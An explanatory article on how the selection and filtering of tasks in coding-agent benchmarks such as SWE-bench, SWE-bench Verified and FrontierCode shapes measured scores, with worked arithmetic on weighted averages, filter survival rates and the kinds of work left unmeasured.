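# How the choice of tasks shapes the measured ability of AI coding agents

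## What does a coding-agent benchmark score measure?

A coding agent is an AI system that changes software by reading a program's files, editing them, and running commands to check whether the edits work. It is built on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model alone only produces text, so developers add software called a scaffold. The scaffold passes the model's commands to a computer, returns the results, and manages the context, which is the code and earlier messages the model has to work from at any moment. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code both supply a scaffold.

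Researchers and companies compare coding agents with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed method of grading. Most of the tasks and much of the vocabulary come from open-source projects, whose code anyone can read. A project keeps its code in a repository, usually on the website GitHub. A user who finds a fault or wants a new feature opens an issue, a ticket that describes the problem in ordinary prose. Somebody then writes a change to the code and submits it as a pull request, which the project's maintainers either merge or reject. Many pull requests also contain tests, which are short programs that run one piece of the code and check the result. Tests make large benchmarks practical because a computer can run them thousands of times without anyone reading the code.

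### One task, from issue to verdict

Early coding benchmarks such as HumanEval (2021) consisted mostly of short, self-contained problems solvable in a few lines of code. In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) instead tested models on whole repositories, using 2,294 tasks from 12 popular Python projects. The best model they tried, Anthropic's Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks.

One of the simpler tasks, which appears in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), comes from Django, a toolkit for building websites. The issue reports that Django accepts usernames with a line break at the end. Django checks each new username against a pattern that permits letters, digits and a few punctuation marks. The pattern ended in `$`, which in Python matches both the end of a text and the position just before a final line break, so these usernames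 passed the check.

The agent receives the text of the issue and the repository as it was before the human fix. It doesn't see that fix or the tests. It has to find the right file and write a patch, which is a list of lines to remove and lines to add. The human fix, which benchmark builders call the reference solution or gold patch, replaces `$` with `\Z`, a symbol that matches only the very end of the text. It makes this change in two places because Django has one validator for plain English characters and another for international ones.

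A grading program then applies the agent's patch and runs two groups of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the reference solution is in place. For the Django task, such a test would submit a username with a trailing line break and check that Django refuses it. Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the reference solution, and they check that the patch hasn't broken existing behavior, such as accepting ordinary usernames. The agent resolves the task only if every test in both groups passes. If the tests cover both validators, an agent that repairs one and overlooks the other gets the same zero as an agent that does nothing. The patch doesn't have to resemble the human one, as long as the code behaves as the tests require.

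Most SWE-bench tasks are bigger than this. Jimenez and colleagues report an average issue of 195 words, an average codebase of 438,000 lines, and an average reference solution that adds or removes about 33 lines in 1.7 files. The average task has around 121 tests, of which nine are fail-to-pass. In 2023, many attempts failed before any test ran, because the patches were malformed. In the main comparison, the grading program could apply only 43% of Claude 2's patches.

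By June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had scored 95.0% on SWE-bench Verified, according to a table that R&D World (2026) compiled from the developers' own documents. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks that OpenAI selected from the original benchmark after engineers had reviewed 1,699 of them. Models have clearly improved a great deal since 2023, but this score is not directly comparable with Claude 2's 1.96%, because both the task set and the setup around the model changed. Claude 2 wrote its patches from files that a search program had picked out as relevant, rather than working as an agent. When Jimenez and colleagues instead gave it exactly the files that the human fix had edited, its score rose to 4.8%. When they also cut those files down to the lines around the edit, it rose to 5.9%, three times the original score.

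### The score as a weighted average

On SWE-bench each task counts as 1 if the agent resolves it and 0 if it does not. The score, or resolve rate, is the average of these ones and zeros over all the tasks. Sorting the tasks into types leaves the average unchanged but brings out what goes into it:

**score = Σ (share of the benchmark) × (success rate on that type)**

Σ means adding the products for all types, and the shares sum to 1. A type can be any grouping that matters for difficulty, such as bug fixes, new features, or tasks from a particular repository. Whoever chose the tasks entirely determines the shares, while the success rates depend largely on the agent.

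Suppose an agent resolves 90% of small bug fixes and 30% of larger redesigns. On a benchmark with 80% bug fixes, it scores 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78%. On a benchmark with 40% bug fixes, the same agent scores 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 54%, which is 24 points lower.

The mix of tasks can also change which of two agents ranks higher. Suppose a second agent resolves 80% of the bug fixes and 50% of the redesigns. It scores 74% on the benchmark with many bug fixes, four points behind the first agent, and 62% on the other, eight points ahead. The first agent leads when bug fixes make up more than two-thirds of the tasks, and the second leads when they make up less. The benchmark's designers choose the share of bug fixes, so their choice can decide which agent ranks higher.

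If a benchmark contains no redesigns, their share is zero and they drop out of the sum. The first agent then scores 90% whether it can do a third of all redesigns or none.

The same arithmetic splits the difference between an old score and a new one into two parts:

**change in score = Σ (change in share) × (old success rate) + Σ (new share) × (change in success rate)**

If neither the agent nor the grading has changed, the second sum is zero, and the score changed only because of the selection of tasks. This holds only if the task types are narrow enough. A new version of a benchmark may keep the same proportion of bug fixes but contain harder ones, in which case "bug fixes" is too broad a type.

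The SWE-bench paper gives a small example of scores differing between task sets. Because the full benchmark was so hard, the paper also introduced SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 tasks sampled to be more self-contained, with a focus on bug fixes. OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo resolved 1.31% of the full set and 2.67% of Lite. In the same comparison, Claude 2 resolved 1.97% and 3.00%. The higher scores on Lite are what one would expect from easier tasks, but the numbers are tiny, since 2.67% of 300 is eight tasks.

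More recent results are less likely to be due to chance. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), by Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, compares eight models on two versions of its FrontierCode benchmark. Claude Opus 5.5 falls from 54.6% on version 1.1 to 45.5% on version 2.0, while Kimi K3, a Chinese model, falls from 44.2% to 17.7%. Cognition's own SWE-2 drops from third place to sixth. The new version draws on 55% more repositories, and its reference solutions change 89% more lines on average. Its grading is also stricter, with 43% more criteria that a solution must meet to score anything, so the change in tasks does not explain the whole drop. The models themselves were the same, but someone who saw only Kimi K3's two scores might have concluded that it had become much worse at programming.

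### What the leading models score

In mid-November 2026, the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis placed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first in its general ranking and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). The coding scores below come from two developers' pages, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The table uses GPT-6 Astra, the September predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, because both pages give figures for it. It includes Claude Fable 5.1 for the same reason.

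| Benchmark | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 49.1% | 45.5% | 42.8% | 41.1% | 32.4% | Anthropic |
| FrontierSWE v2 | 69.9% | 62.3% | 65.5% | 61.2% | 56.3% | Anthropic |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | – | – | 57.9% | – | 55.8% | OpenAI |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | – | – | 74.1% | – | 67.4% | OpenAI |

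A dash means that the developer's table has no entry for that model. The Gemini scores come from a competitor's page.

How two models compare can depend on which tasks a benchmark uses. Opus 5.5 is ahead of GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCode 2.0 but behind it on FrontierSWE v2. The comparison with GPT-6 Astra varies more for Gemini 3.8 Flash, a cheaper Google model that OpenAI also lists. Gemini 3.8 Flash scores 73.8% on DeepSWE v1.1, practically level with GPT-6 Astra. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, whose tasks an agent carries out through the command line, it scores 19.1%, about a third of GPT-6 Astra's result.

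The percentages also don't all mean the same thing. FrontierCode graders award points for a list of weighted criteria, and a solution that fails any essential criterion receives zero. Fable 5.2's score of 49.1% is therefore not a resolve rate, and it does not mean that the model solved 49.1% of the tasks.

Each score also applies to a particular set-up. Anthropic's table gives FrontierCode results for Fable 5.2 at "Xhigh" effort and for Gemini 4 Carbon at medium. Effort is a setting for how much work a model does before it answers. The scaffold also matters, so Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports coding results for each pair of model and scaffold, with 67 for GPT-6 Astra in Codex and 70 for Fable 5.1 in Claude Code.

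A benchmark score also depends on the wording of the instructions. For the older FrontierCode 1.1, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra an extra message asking it to avoid needless test files, reuse existing code and follow the project's conventions, with "clean, mergeable code" as the goal. These qualities are close to the ones FrontierCode grades. OpenAI says that Codex contains a similar message and that it did not tune the wording for the benchmark. The score therefore fairly describes what a Codex user would get, but it is less suited to comparing GPT-6 Astra with models that ran without such a message.

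### Three claims that rest on one number

People use the same benchmark score to support three claims: that the agent solved the benchmark's tasks, that it would solve similar tasks, and that it is capable in general. Each claim needs more evidence than the one before it.

A resolve rate of 80% means that an agent, with a given model, scaffold and settings, passed every required test on four in five of the benchmark's tasks. Unless the tests are faulty, there is little doubt that it solved those tasks. The average doesn't show which tasks the agent solved, and these can differ considerably between agents. In one of the 2023 experiments, Claude 2 resolved 110 tasks and SWE-Llama 13b, a much smaller model that the SWE-bench team had trained for the purpose, resolved 91. Claude 2 solved only 42% of the 91 tasks that SWE-Llama solved.

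Predicting success on similar tasks is an inference from a sample, and statistics can measure part of the uncertainty. If an agent resolves 400 of 500 tasks, the usual 95% margin of error is about 3.5 percentage points either way. That calculation assumes that the tasks were drawn at random from the target work, the body of real work that the score is meant to describe. Benchmark builders do not draw tasks at random. SWE-bench began with about 90,000 pull requests and kept the 2,294 that met its conditions, one of which was that a usable test existed. The margin of error accounts for chance variation in a random draw, but not for the exclusion of tasks that failed the conditions. It also does not account for the possibility that a model was trained on the solutions, which is one reason OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified in February 2026.

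Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) shows how badly the inference can fail. SWE-2 scored 92.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, slightly ahead of Fable 5.1 at 91.4%. On Terminal-Bench 4, a later benchmark in the same series, SWE-2 scored 27.3% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. The earlier scores suggest that the two agents are about equally good at command-line work and rarely fail, but on the later benchmark both failed often and Fable 5.1 succeeded about twice as often as SWE-2.

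A coding score measures only a small part of general capability, which also includes mathematics, science, writing and much else. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one overall index and also computes separate indices by subject. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra leads the overall index with 166 points to Fable 5.1's 164, but trails Fable 5.1 by 164 to 167 on the software engineering index. The gaps are small, and both models are near the top of both indices. A strong coding score is therefore some evidence that a model is strong overall, but it is a poor guide to which of two strong models is more capable overall.

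## How does a code change become a benchmark task?

SWE-bench kept about one in 41 of the pull requests it collected. The rest failed at least one of seven conditions, which concern the project, how its developers recorded their work, and how the tests behave. Later benchmarks of the same type use similar conditions.

### The seven conditions

The repository must be popular. SWE-bench drew its 12 repositories from the 100 most downloaded Python packages in August 2023. Jimenez and colleagues expected popular projects to have better maintenance, clearer rules for contributors and better test coverage. This requirement excludes small and little-used projects.

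The expectation about tests may be wrong. Amore, Berman and Jiang (2026), in *The Impact of Documentation on Test Engagement in Pull Requests in OSS*, examined pull requests that 160 open-source projects merged in 2025. They measured how often a change to a project's main code also touched a test file, and found practically no correlation with popularity on GitHub. (Touching a test file is not the same as testing well, so popular projects could still have better tests.)

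A repository's popularity also seems to have little effect on scores. *Automated Benchmark Generation for Repository-Level Coding Tasks* (Vergopoulos, Müller and Vechev, 2025) introduces SWEE-Bench, a benchmark built from repositories with a median of 365 stars (GitHub's version of a "like"), compared with about 16,000 for SWE-bench. OpenAI's GPT-4o resolved 15.1% of the tasks on SWEE-Bench and 16.6% on SWE-bench. It resolved 10.2% on a third set, which used applications instead of libraries (packages of code for other programs to use). The smaller GPT-4o mini scored between 8% and 9% on all three. Both are 2024 models that failed most tasks on every set, so the gaps may be different for current agents.

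Next, the project's maintainers must have merged the change. This requirement excludes rejected and abandoned proposals and gives the benchmark a reference solution that the maintainers accepted.

The pull request must also resolve an issue, because the text of the issue becomes the task description. The pull request's own description can reveal the solution, since developers often write it after finishing the fix. SWE-bench found linked issues by scanning pull requests for phrases such as "fixes #24". This method excludes any fix a maintainer made without opening an issue, even if the fix is well tested.

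Fourth, the pull request must edit test files. SWE-bench checked only whether the path of an edited file contained a word such as "test" or "testing". Changes that a developer tested only by hand fail this condition, as do most documentation fixes.

The builders have to run the code to check the remaining conditions. They install the project as it was before the fix, add the new tests and run them. They then apply the human fix and run the tests again. If the project doesn't install or the tests don't run, they discard the task.

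A task must also have at least one fail-to-pass test, since otherwise an agent could pass by doing nothing. This excludes much refactoring (reorganizing code without changing what it does), because the same tests usually pass before and after a successful refactoring.

Finally, the first run must not produce an import error or an attribute error. Python raises these errors when a program refers to something by a name that doesn't exist. Suppose a pull request adds a function called `parse_duration`, along with a test that calls it. The test would stop with one of these errors on the old code. An agent that has read only the issue might write an equally good function, call it `read_duration`, and fail the test. Jimenez and colleagues removed such tasks because even a human developer might have no way to guess the name.

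This rule removes many new features, because they often come with new names. *SWE-Bench++* (Wang, Ramalho and colleagues, 2025) instead treats certain build failures before the fix as a sign that the pull request adds a feature, and uses the newly added tests that pass after the human change as the fail-to-pass tests. In a sample of 488 of its tasks, 38.5% of the issues were feature requests, compared with about 9% in SWE-bench. The difference in rules probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since SWE-Bench++ also covers 11 programming languages and almost 4,000 repositories.

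### How many changes survive

Jimenez and colleagues collected 93,139 pull requests from the 12 repositories. Of these, 11,407 (12.2%) were merged, resolved an issue and edited test files. They then ran the code and kept 2,294 tasks, which is 20.1% of those 11,407 and 2.5% of the original pull requests.

The share of candidates that survived varied by project. Django kept 850 of its 2,880, while Pylint, a tool that checks Python code for mistakes, kept 57 of 787. As a result, Django supplied 18% of the pull requests but 37% of the tasks, so it counts for more than a third of the score, although nobody chose that weighting.

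*SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) automated the process and applied it to a large part of GitHub. Its tasks cover 20 programming languages and are mainly for training agents, but the conditions are much the same as SWE-bench's.

| Stage | Pull requests left | Share of previous stage | Share of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collected | 29,511,758 | – | 100% |
| With tests | 8,593,722 | 29.1% | 29.1% |
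| Also linked to an issue | 805,598 | 9.4% | 2.7% |
| In a suitable repository | 583,809 | 72.5% | 2.0% |
| Runs, with a fail-to-pass test | 41,349 | 7.1% | 0.14% |
| Clear issue text | 33,049 | 79.9% | 0.11% |
| Same result in three runs | 32,079 | 97.1% | 0.11% |

About one pull request in 920 became a task. The repository filter is mostly meant to save money on installation. For common languages such as Python and Java, it requires at least 25 stars and 15 closed issues, which keeps about a fifth of the repositories but about four-fifths of the potential tasks. Three language models rated the clarity of each issue's text, and a task stayed only if all three found the text adequate.

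The number of pull requests each stage removes overstates the importance of the early stages. The test requirement removed almost 21 million, but many of those would have failed a later condition anyway. The share that each stage keeps is a better guide. The stage that runs the code keeps the smallest share, followed by the one that requires a link to an issue.

### Unsuitable work and failed installations

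A change can drop out because of the kind of work it is or because nobody could get the project running. A refactoring with no fail-to-pass test is a different kind of work from the bug fixes that stay in the benchmark, but a bug fix in a program that won't install may be just like them. The stage that kept 7.1% in SWE-rebench V2 removed changes for both reasons.

Vergopoulos and colleagues built SWEE-Bench with an automatic installer, SetUpAgent. They first tried it on 2,377 repositories, and it failed on 1,863. They then took 2,115 merged pull requests, all with linked issues and edited tests, from repositories where it had succeeded once. SetUpAgent worked for 1,513 of these pull requests (72%), and 885 of those 1,513 (58%) ran properly and had a fail-to-pass test. Installation and testing removed similar numbers of pull requests (602 and 628), but the earlier repository failures made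 installation the bigger obstacle overall.

For SWE-bench, the removals can be divided only roughly among the filters. Jimenez and colleagues report that installing the projects and running the tests generally removed half of the candidates. That leaves about 5,700, so the fail-to-pass condition and the rule on import and attribute errors together must have removed around 60% of these.

Many installation failures come from the tools and the budget. Badertdinov and colleagues tested automated installation on 103 tasks known to be installable because people had already written working instructions for them. A fixed sequence of automated steps succeeded on 12% of the tasks at the first attempt. The best agent, which could read error messages and try again, succeeded on 27% in one run and 63% with ten runs. For the full dataset, the team still allowed only one run per repository to keep costs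 down. Wang and colleagues likewise got about 2.4 times as many pull requests running as SetUpAgent did from the same pool of 2,377.

More effort only partly solves the problem. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) spent an average of ten hours per repository setting up the software by hand for *SWE-bench Multimodal*, a benchmark of JavaScript tasks that involve images, but could install and test only 679 of 1,478 candidates (46%).

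Installation failures also change which software the benchmark contains. In SWE-Bench++, about 41% of Python pull requests got through the installation stage, compared with roughly 10% in C, C++ and C#. SWE-rebench V2 requires the whole project to run inside a single container, a package that holds a program and everything it needs. This rules out many systems that depend on several services or an external database.

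### How people screened SWE-bench Verified

A task can meet all seven conditions and still be unfair. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user reported that the library ignored a setting called `copy`. The maintainers decided to retire the setting, and their test requires a warning with wording they had settled on in the pull request discussion, which the agent can't see. An agent that made the setting work instead would fail.

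OpenAI hired 93 developers with Python experience to review 1,699 randomly chosen SWE-bench tasks. Three developers independently rated each task from 0 to 3 on how much the issue left unsaid and how likely the fail-to-pass tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI discarded a task if any reviewer gave it a 2 or 3 on either measure or flagged another major problem. The reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests. Many tasks had both problems, and OpenAI discarded 68.3% in total.

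That left about 540 tasks, from which OpenAI chose 500. It included as many as possible of the tasks that reviewers expected to take more than an hour, then filled the remaining places at random. Only 45 of the 500 are such long tasks, although they made up about 22% of the tasks under review. So roughly 12% of the long tasks passed the screening, compared with about 37% of the shorter ones. Long tasks may be harder to describe and test fairly.

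The change in tasks roughly doubled GPT-4o's score, from 16% on the original SWE-bench with the best open-source scaffold to 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified.

OpenAI argues that a larger share of easy tasks may explain part of the increase, but not all of it. It sorted the tasks into bands by how long a developer would need to solve them, and averaged the results of several scaffolds within each band. If the screening had only changed the share of tasks in each band, the success rate within each band would have stayed the same. It stayed roughly the same for SWE-bench Lite, which deliberately selects easier tasks. For SWE-bench Verified, the rates within the bands rose, most clearly in the two easiest bands, which contain the most tasks. OpenAI concludes that the screening removed impossible tasks at every level of difficulty.

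The argument shows that more changed than the proportions of the bands, but not that every discarded task was impossible. If GPT-4o would have scored 16% on all 1,699 tasks and 33.2% on the 31.7% that passed the screening, it must have scored about 8% on the rest (0.317 × 33.2% + 0.683 × 8% ≈ 16%). So it apparently solved some of the tasks that OpenAI discarded. OpenAI describes the screening as probably "overzealous", and preferred losing good tasks to keeping bad ones. It later found that some faulty tasks had still passed.

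A vague issue can be hard but still solvable. Developers regularly receive vague requests and have to work out what the user wants. Removing vague issues from a benchmark makes it fairer to the agent but less like real project work.

### The case for the filters

The filters discard many code changes, but they make automatic grading possible. Automated installation for SWE-rebench V2 cost about $1,900 for 21,692 repositories, or nine cents each. Building the test environments took another 26,400 hours of computing time. After that, grading another agent takes only computing time. Screening for SWE-bench Verified took more than 5,000 individual reviews of the tasks alone. If people had to judge the solutions, they would have to repeat the work for every new agent.

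The grading is also repeatable. Badertdinov and colleagues ran each task's tests three times and removed 970 tasks whose results varied. Yang and colleagues ran theirs ten times and dropped the inconsistent tests. If the tests are stable, the same patch should get the same result later or in another laboratory, so researchers can compare agents tested months apart.

The tests are an objective standard in the sense that nobody adjusts them to suit a particular agent. The project's developers usually wrote them to check a human's work, often years before the agent existed. A company can't raise its model's score by judging its solutions leniently.

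These are strong reasons to use filtered tasks when comparing two agents on the same kind of work, but they give less support for treating the result as a measure of ability in software development as a whole.

### How much work goes unmeasured

A simple calculation puts limits on what a score can reveal about the discarded changes. In SWE-rebench V2, 29% of the pull requests came with tests. Suppose that an agent would succeed on 80% of those, and let *u* be its unknown success rate on the other 71%. Then:

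**success on all changes = 0.29 × 0.80 + 0.71 × *u***

The agent's overall success rate is 23% if it fails on every change without tests (*u* = 0) and 94% if it succeeds on all of them (*u* = 1). The benchmark alone can't narrow this range. Even a perfect score on the changes with tests would leave an equally wide range, from 29% to 100%.

Both extremes are implausible. An agent that succeeds on 80% of the changes with tests is unlikely to fail on all of those without them. If its success rate on changes without tests, *u*, is between 40% and 80%, the overall rate is between 52% and 80%. But this narrower range depends on the assumed range for *u*, which nothing in the benchmark supports.

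The share of code changes that include tests varies between datasets. Amore and colleagues, who counted only merged changes to a project's main code, found an average of 37% per repository. Changes in busier repositories included tests more often, so the share across all pull requests was higher, at about 46%. According to *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?* (2026), the share of agent-written pull requests that touch a test file rose from 31% to 52% during 2025. Replacing 29% with 52% in the example narrows the range to between 42% and 90%.

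The calculation also favors the benchmark, because it assumes the 80% is correct for all changes with tests. But fewer than 0.4% of those changes became tasks in SWE-rebench V2, and these were not a random sample.

When a code change comes without tests, someone can sometimes write them afterwards. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to do this. Starting from 6 million merged pull requests, the agents installed the projects and wrote fail-to-pass tests and task descriptions, which produced 100,000 tasks. Four doctoral students checked 100 of these and judged 94 valid. That is a good result, but the check covered only finished tasks, so it provides little information about the millions of pull requests that didn't become tasks.

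In *ADAPT*, Haratian, Akar and Tüzün (2026) measured the share of code changes for which an agent could write new tests. The agent saw the human change and produced at least one working fail-to-pass test for 383 of 426 pull requests (90%). The pull requests came from SWE-bench Verified, so developers had already shown that each could be tested, and the figure for ordinary untested changes may be much lower. The method also treats the human change as the definition of correct behavior, so its tests could reject a different but equally good solution.

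A code change can also become a task without a linked issue, with some loss of quality. Badertdinov and colleagues released more than 120,000 additional tasks of this kind, using a language model to write each description from the pull request. When they checked 509 of these descriptions, 23% revealed some implementation detail, but only 2.4% revealed the solution outright. They describe these tasks as a larger but less reliable resource.

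Comparing the same agent on kept and discarded changes would settle the value of *u*, but no existing study quite does this. *RealSWE* (2026) compares 381 tasks that its builders selected for having complete information with 848 that they excluded. The selected tasks were no easier or smaller than the excluded ones. But all 1,229 came from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, another benchmark of this type, so even the excluded tasks had already passed the filters that discard changes.

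*Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) covers code changes both with and without tests. Among agent-written pull requests that modified a project's main code, maintainers merged 62% of the 2,176 that included test changes and 77% of the 2,211 that did not. These merge rates alone don't establish that agents do better on changes without tests, because those changes may have been smaller or maintainers may have examined them less closely.

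A direct study would run the same agent on a random sample of discarded changes and a matching sample of benchmark tasks. Developers would write tests for the discarded changes or judge the agent's solutions to them by hand. The study would be expensive because people would have to do much of the grading, which the filters exist to avoid.

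## What kinds of work are left in the benchmarks?

SWE-bench Verified, the 500 tasks that remained after OpenAI's screening, consists mostly of small bug fixes in a few well-known Python projects. Zhao, Poskitt and Lo (2026), in *Pairing Matters*, count the tasks from each repository:

| Repository | Purpose | Tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Django | Building websites | 231 | 46.2% |
| SymPy | Algebra and calculus | 75 | 15.0% |
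| Sphinx | Writing documentation | 44 | 8.8% |
| Matplotlib | Drawing charts | 34 | 6.8% |
| scikit-learn | Machine learning | 32 | 6.4% |
| Seven others | Various | 84 | 16.8% |

Django accounts for about 46% of the tasks, up from 37% in the original SWE-bench. An agent that improved by ten percentage points on Django alone would gain 4.6 points overall. Flask, another toolkit for websites, has a single task, worth 0.2 points. All twelve projects are libraries or tools for other programmers, so the benchmark contains no mobile apps, games or payroll systems.

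### Mostly less than an hour's work

OpenAI's reviewers also estimated how long each task would take a developer. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* by Brand and Denain (2025), an analysis for Epoch AI, compares these estimates with the size of the reference solutions.

| Estimated time | Tasks | Share | Average lines changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 194 | 38.8% | 5 |
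| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 261 | 52.2% | 14 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 42 | 8.4% | 50 |
| Over 4 hours | 3 | 0.6% | – |

The estimates cover deciding on a solution and writing it, and they assume a developer who can find one. They may be too low. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had engineers fix six of the issues, and the four from the shortest band took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Six issues are too few to correct the estimates for the rest, and it is unclear how well the engineers knew the code. But the reference solutions get longer from each band to the next, so the order of the bands is probably right even if the times are not.

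Brand and Denain cite an Amazon analysis that labels 87% of the tasks as bug fixes, 9% as feature requests and 4% as refactorings. *RealSWE*'s classifier labeled 86.4% as bug fixes and the rest as feature requests.

To solve a typical task, an agent has to find its way around a large codebase, use its tools reliably and locate the few lines that cause the problem. It rarely has to design anything. Brand and Denain argue that a near-perfect score would be strong evidence that models can fix small and medium-sized issues in Python projects on their own. They do not extend this conclusion to system design, new features or the private codebases that most software engineers work on. The leading models have since reached near-perfect scores. The tasks are also old, with half the issues dating from 2020 or earlier and one about moving Django projects from Python 2 to Python 3.

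### The same label can cover different changes

A bug fix can mean replacing one character or reworking a component that half the project depends on. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan, 2026) therefore measured the reference solutions to 2,487 Python tasks from five benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Gym Lite consist mostly of bug fixes, while FEA-Bench, FeatBench and FeatureBench consist mostly of new features.

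They describe each change by its spread, novelty and centrality. Spread is how widely the edits range across the project's files and directories. Novelty is the share of changed lines that are additions. Centrality combines four facts about the code the change touches: how many other parts of the program use it, how many parts it uses, how often developers have recently modified it, and how large and complex its functions are.

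Novelty is the easiest measure to work out by hand. It is the number of added lines divided by the total number of added and deleted lines. The fix for Django's username bug replaces two lines, which counts as two deletions and two additions, so its novelty is 2 / (2 + 2) = 0.5. A change that only adds code scores 1, and one that only deletes code scores 0. The name is a little misleading, because a new comment line raises novelty as much as a line of a new algorithm.

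Spread is harder to capture in one number. Shayanfar and colleagues calculate how evenly a change divides its lines among the files it touches, using a formula called normalized entropy:

**entropy = −Σ (p × log₂ p) / log₂ n**

Here *n* is the number of files and *p* is each file's share of the changed lines. A patch that changes 90 lines in one file and 10 in another scores 0.47, while an even split scores 1. The formula ignores how far apart the files are in the project, so the researchers also calculate the share of the project's directories that a change reaches. They use only this directory measure to compare the spread of whole benchmarks, because single-file changes always have zero entropy and make up most of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Gym Lite.

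Every pair of benchmarks differed on at least two of the three properties. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Gym Lite differed on all three, although both take their bug reports from GitHub issues.

The three feature benchmarks differ in ways that fit how they were built, so a team would learn something different from each about how well an agent adds features. FeatBench accepts only changes to existing functions, and its novelty is similar to that of SWE-Gym Lite, a bug-fix benchmark. FeatureBench deletes at least 100 lines of working code and requires the agent to restore what the code did, so its reference solutions consist almost entirely of additions. FEA-Bench selects changes that add new functions or classes. It has the lowest centrality of the three, probably because little else in a program depends on newly added code.

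### Which changes agents resolve

Shayanfar and colleagues ran six agents, three with Claude models and three with Qwen models, on all the tasks, for a total of 14,922 runs. For all six agents, changes with low spread and low centrality were more common among successful runs than failed ones. The pattern for novelty was less regular. Successful runs more often involved changes that were almost all additions or almost all deletions, while failed runs more often involved a mixture. A mixture often means adapting existing code, which may be harder than adding code beside it.

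These associations are modest, with Cramér's V ranging from 0.14 to 0.35 (0 means no association and 1 a perfect one). The researchers report, for example, what share of the successful runs involved low-spread changes, but not what share of low-spread changes the agents resolved, so the associations don't show the success rate for each kind of change. Because FEA-Bench supplies more than half of the tasks, some of the pattern may also come from differences between the benchmarks rather than between the changes.

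*What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (Al-Haque and Johnson, 2026) found a similar pattern across 45,769 tasks. Its statistical model predicted whether an agent would solve a task in at least one of several attempts. Given one solved and one unsolved task, the model assigned the solved task a higher chance of success 86% of the time. The strongest predictors of failure were many deleted lines, many separate edits and long stretches of unchanged code between the edits. Failure was also more likely in large repositories. All the attempts came from one model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, in one scaffold, so other agents may struggle with different tasks.

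If these patterns hold more widely, SWE-bench Verified contains a high proportion of the changes that are easiest for agents. Its typical reference solution edits a few lines in a single file. Agents would probably score lower on work that requires coordinated edits across a project.

A passing patch can also be much larger or smaller than the human one, and the resolve rate doesn't reflect this. Shayanfar and colleagues found that, on the 1,083 tasks Claude Opus 4.6 resolved, its patches tended to be larger than the reference solutions on FeatBench and smaller on FeatureBench. Missing documentation may explain part of the difference on FeatureBench, since comments and similar text make up about a third of the lines in its reference solutions and an agent can often pass the tests without restoring them. The Qwen agents, by contrast, edited more than twice as many files as the human developer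 in roughly 60% to 70% of their successful runs.

### What developers ask agents to do

SWE-bench Pro, which has larger tasks in several programming languages, is less dominated by bug fixes. *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (Slinko, Golubev and Titov, 2026) classifies 54.7% of its tasks as new features and 39.1% as bug fixes. *RealSWE* classifies the same tasks as 43.2% features and 56.5% bug fixes. One likely reason for the difference is that the *RealSWE* classifier read only the problem statement and not the requirements that accompany each task.

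The balance between features and bug fixes matters because features seem to be harder. In *RealSWE*'s 381 tasks, the average reference solution changes 187 lines for a feature and 82 for a bug fix. All seven models that *RealSWE* tested resolved a smaller share of the features than of the bug fixes. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, resolved 48.3% of the features and 59.4% of the bug fixes when given the original task descriptions.

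SWE-bench Pro contains little besides features and bug fixes under either classification. Slinko and colleagues put 93.8% of its tasks in these two categories. The *RealSWE* classifier placed only two of the 731 tasks outside them, both refactorings.

Slinko and colleagues at the software company JetBrains compared this mix with 4,782 sessions in which developers used a coding agent inside the company's programming tools. About half the sessions contained a single message from the developer. The researchers focused on the roughly one-third with at least three messages and used a language model to sort those messages into 16 types. Bug fixes accounted for 25.9% of messages and new features for 18.9%, together about 45%. Developers also asked general programming questions (9.7%) and questions about how their project's code worked (6.1%). Other messages asked the agent to plan a change, review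 code or run a command. Developers often switched between types within a session.

The 93.8% and 45% figures differ partly because one counts tasks and the other counts messages. A developer who requests a feature, asks two questions about it and then tells the agent to run the tests has sent four messages about one piece of work. The labels are also uncertain. When three language models classified the same 100 sessions, pairs of models agreed on about 76% of the labels on average, and there were no human labels to check them against. Even so, a benchmark that sends one request and grades one patch doesn't measure how well the agent answers questions, plans or reviews.

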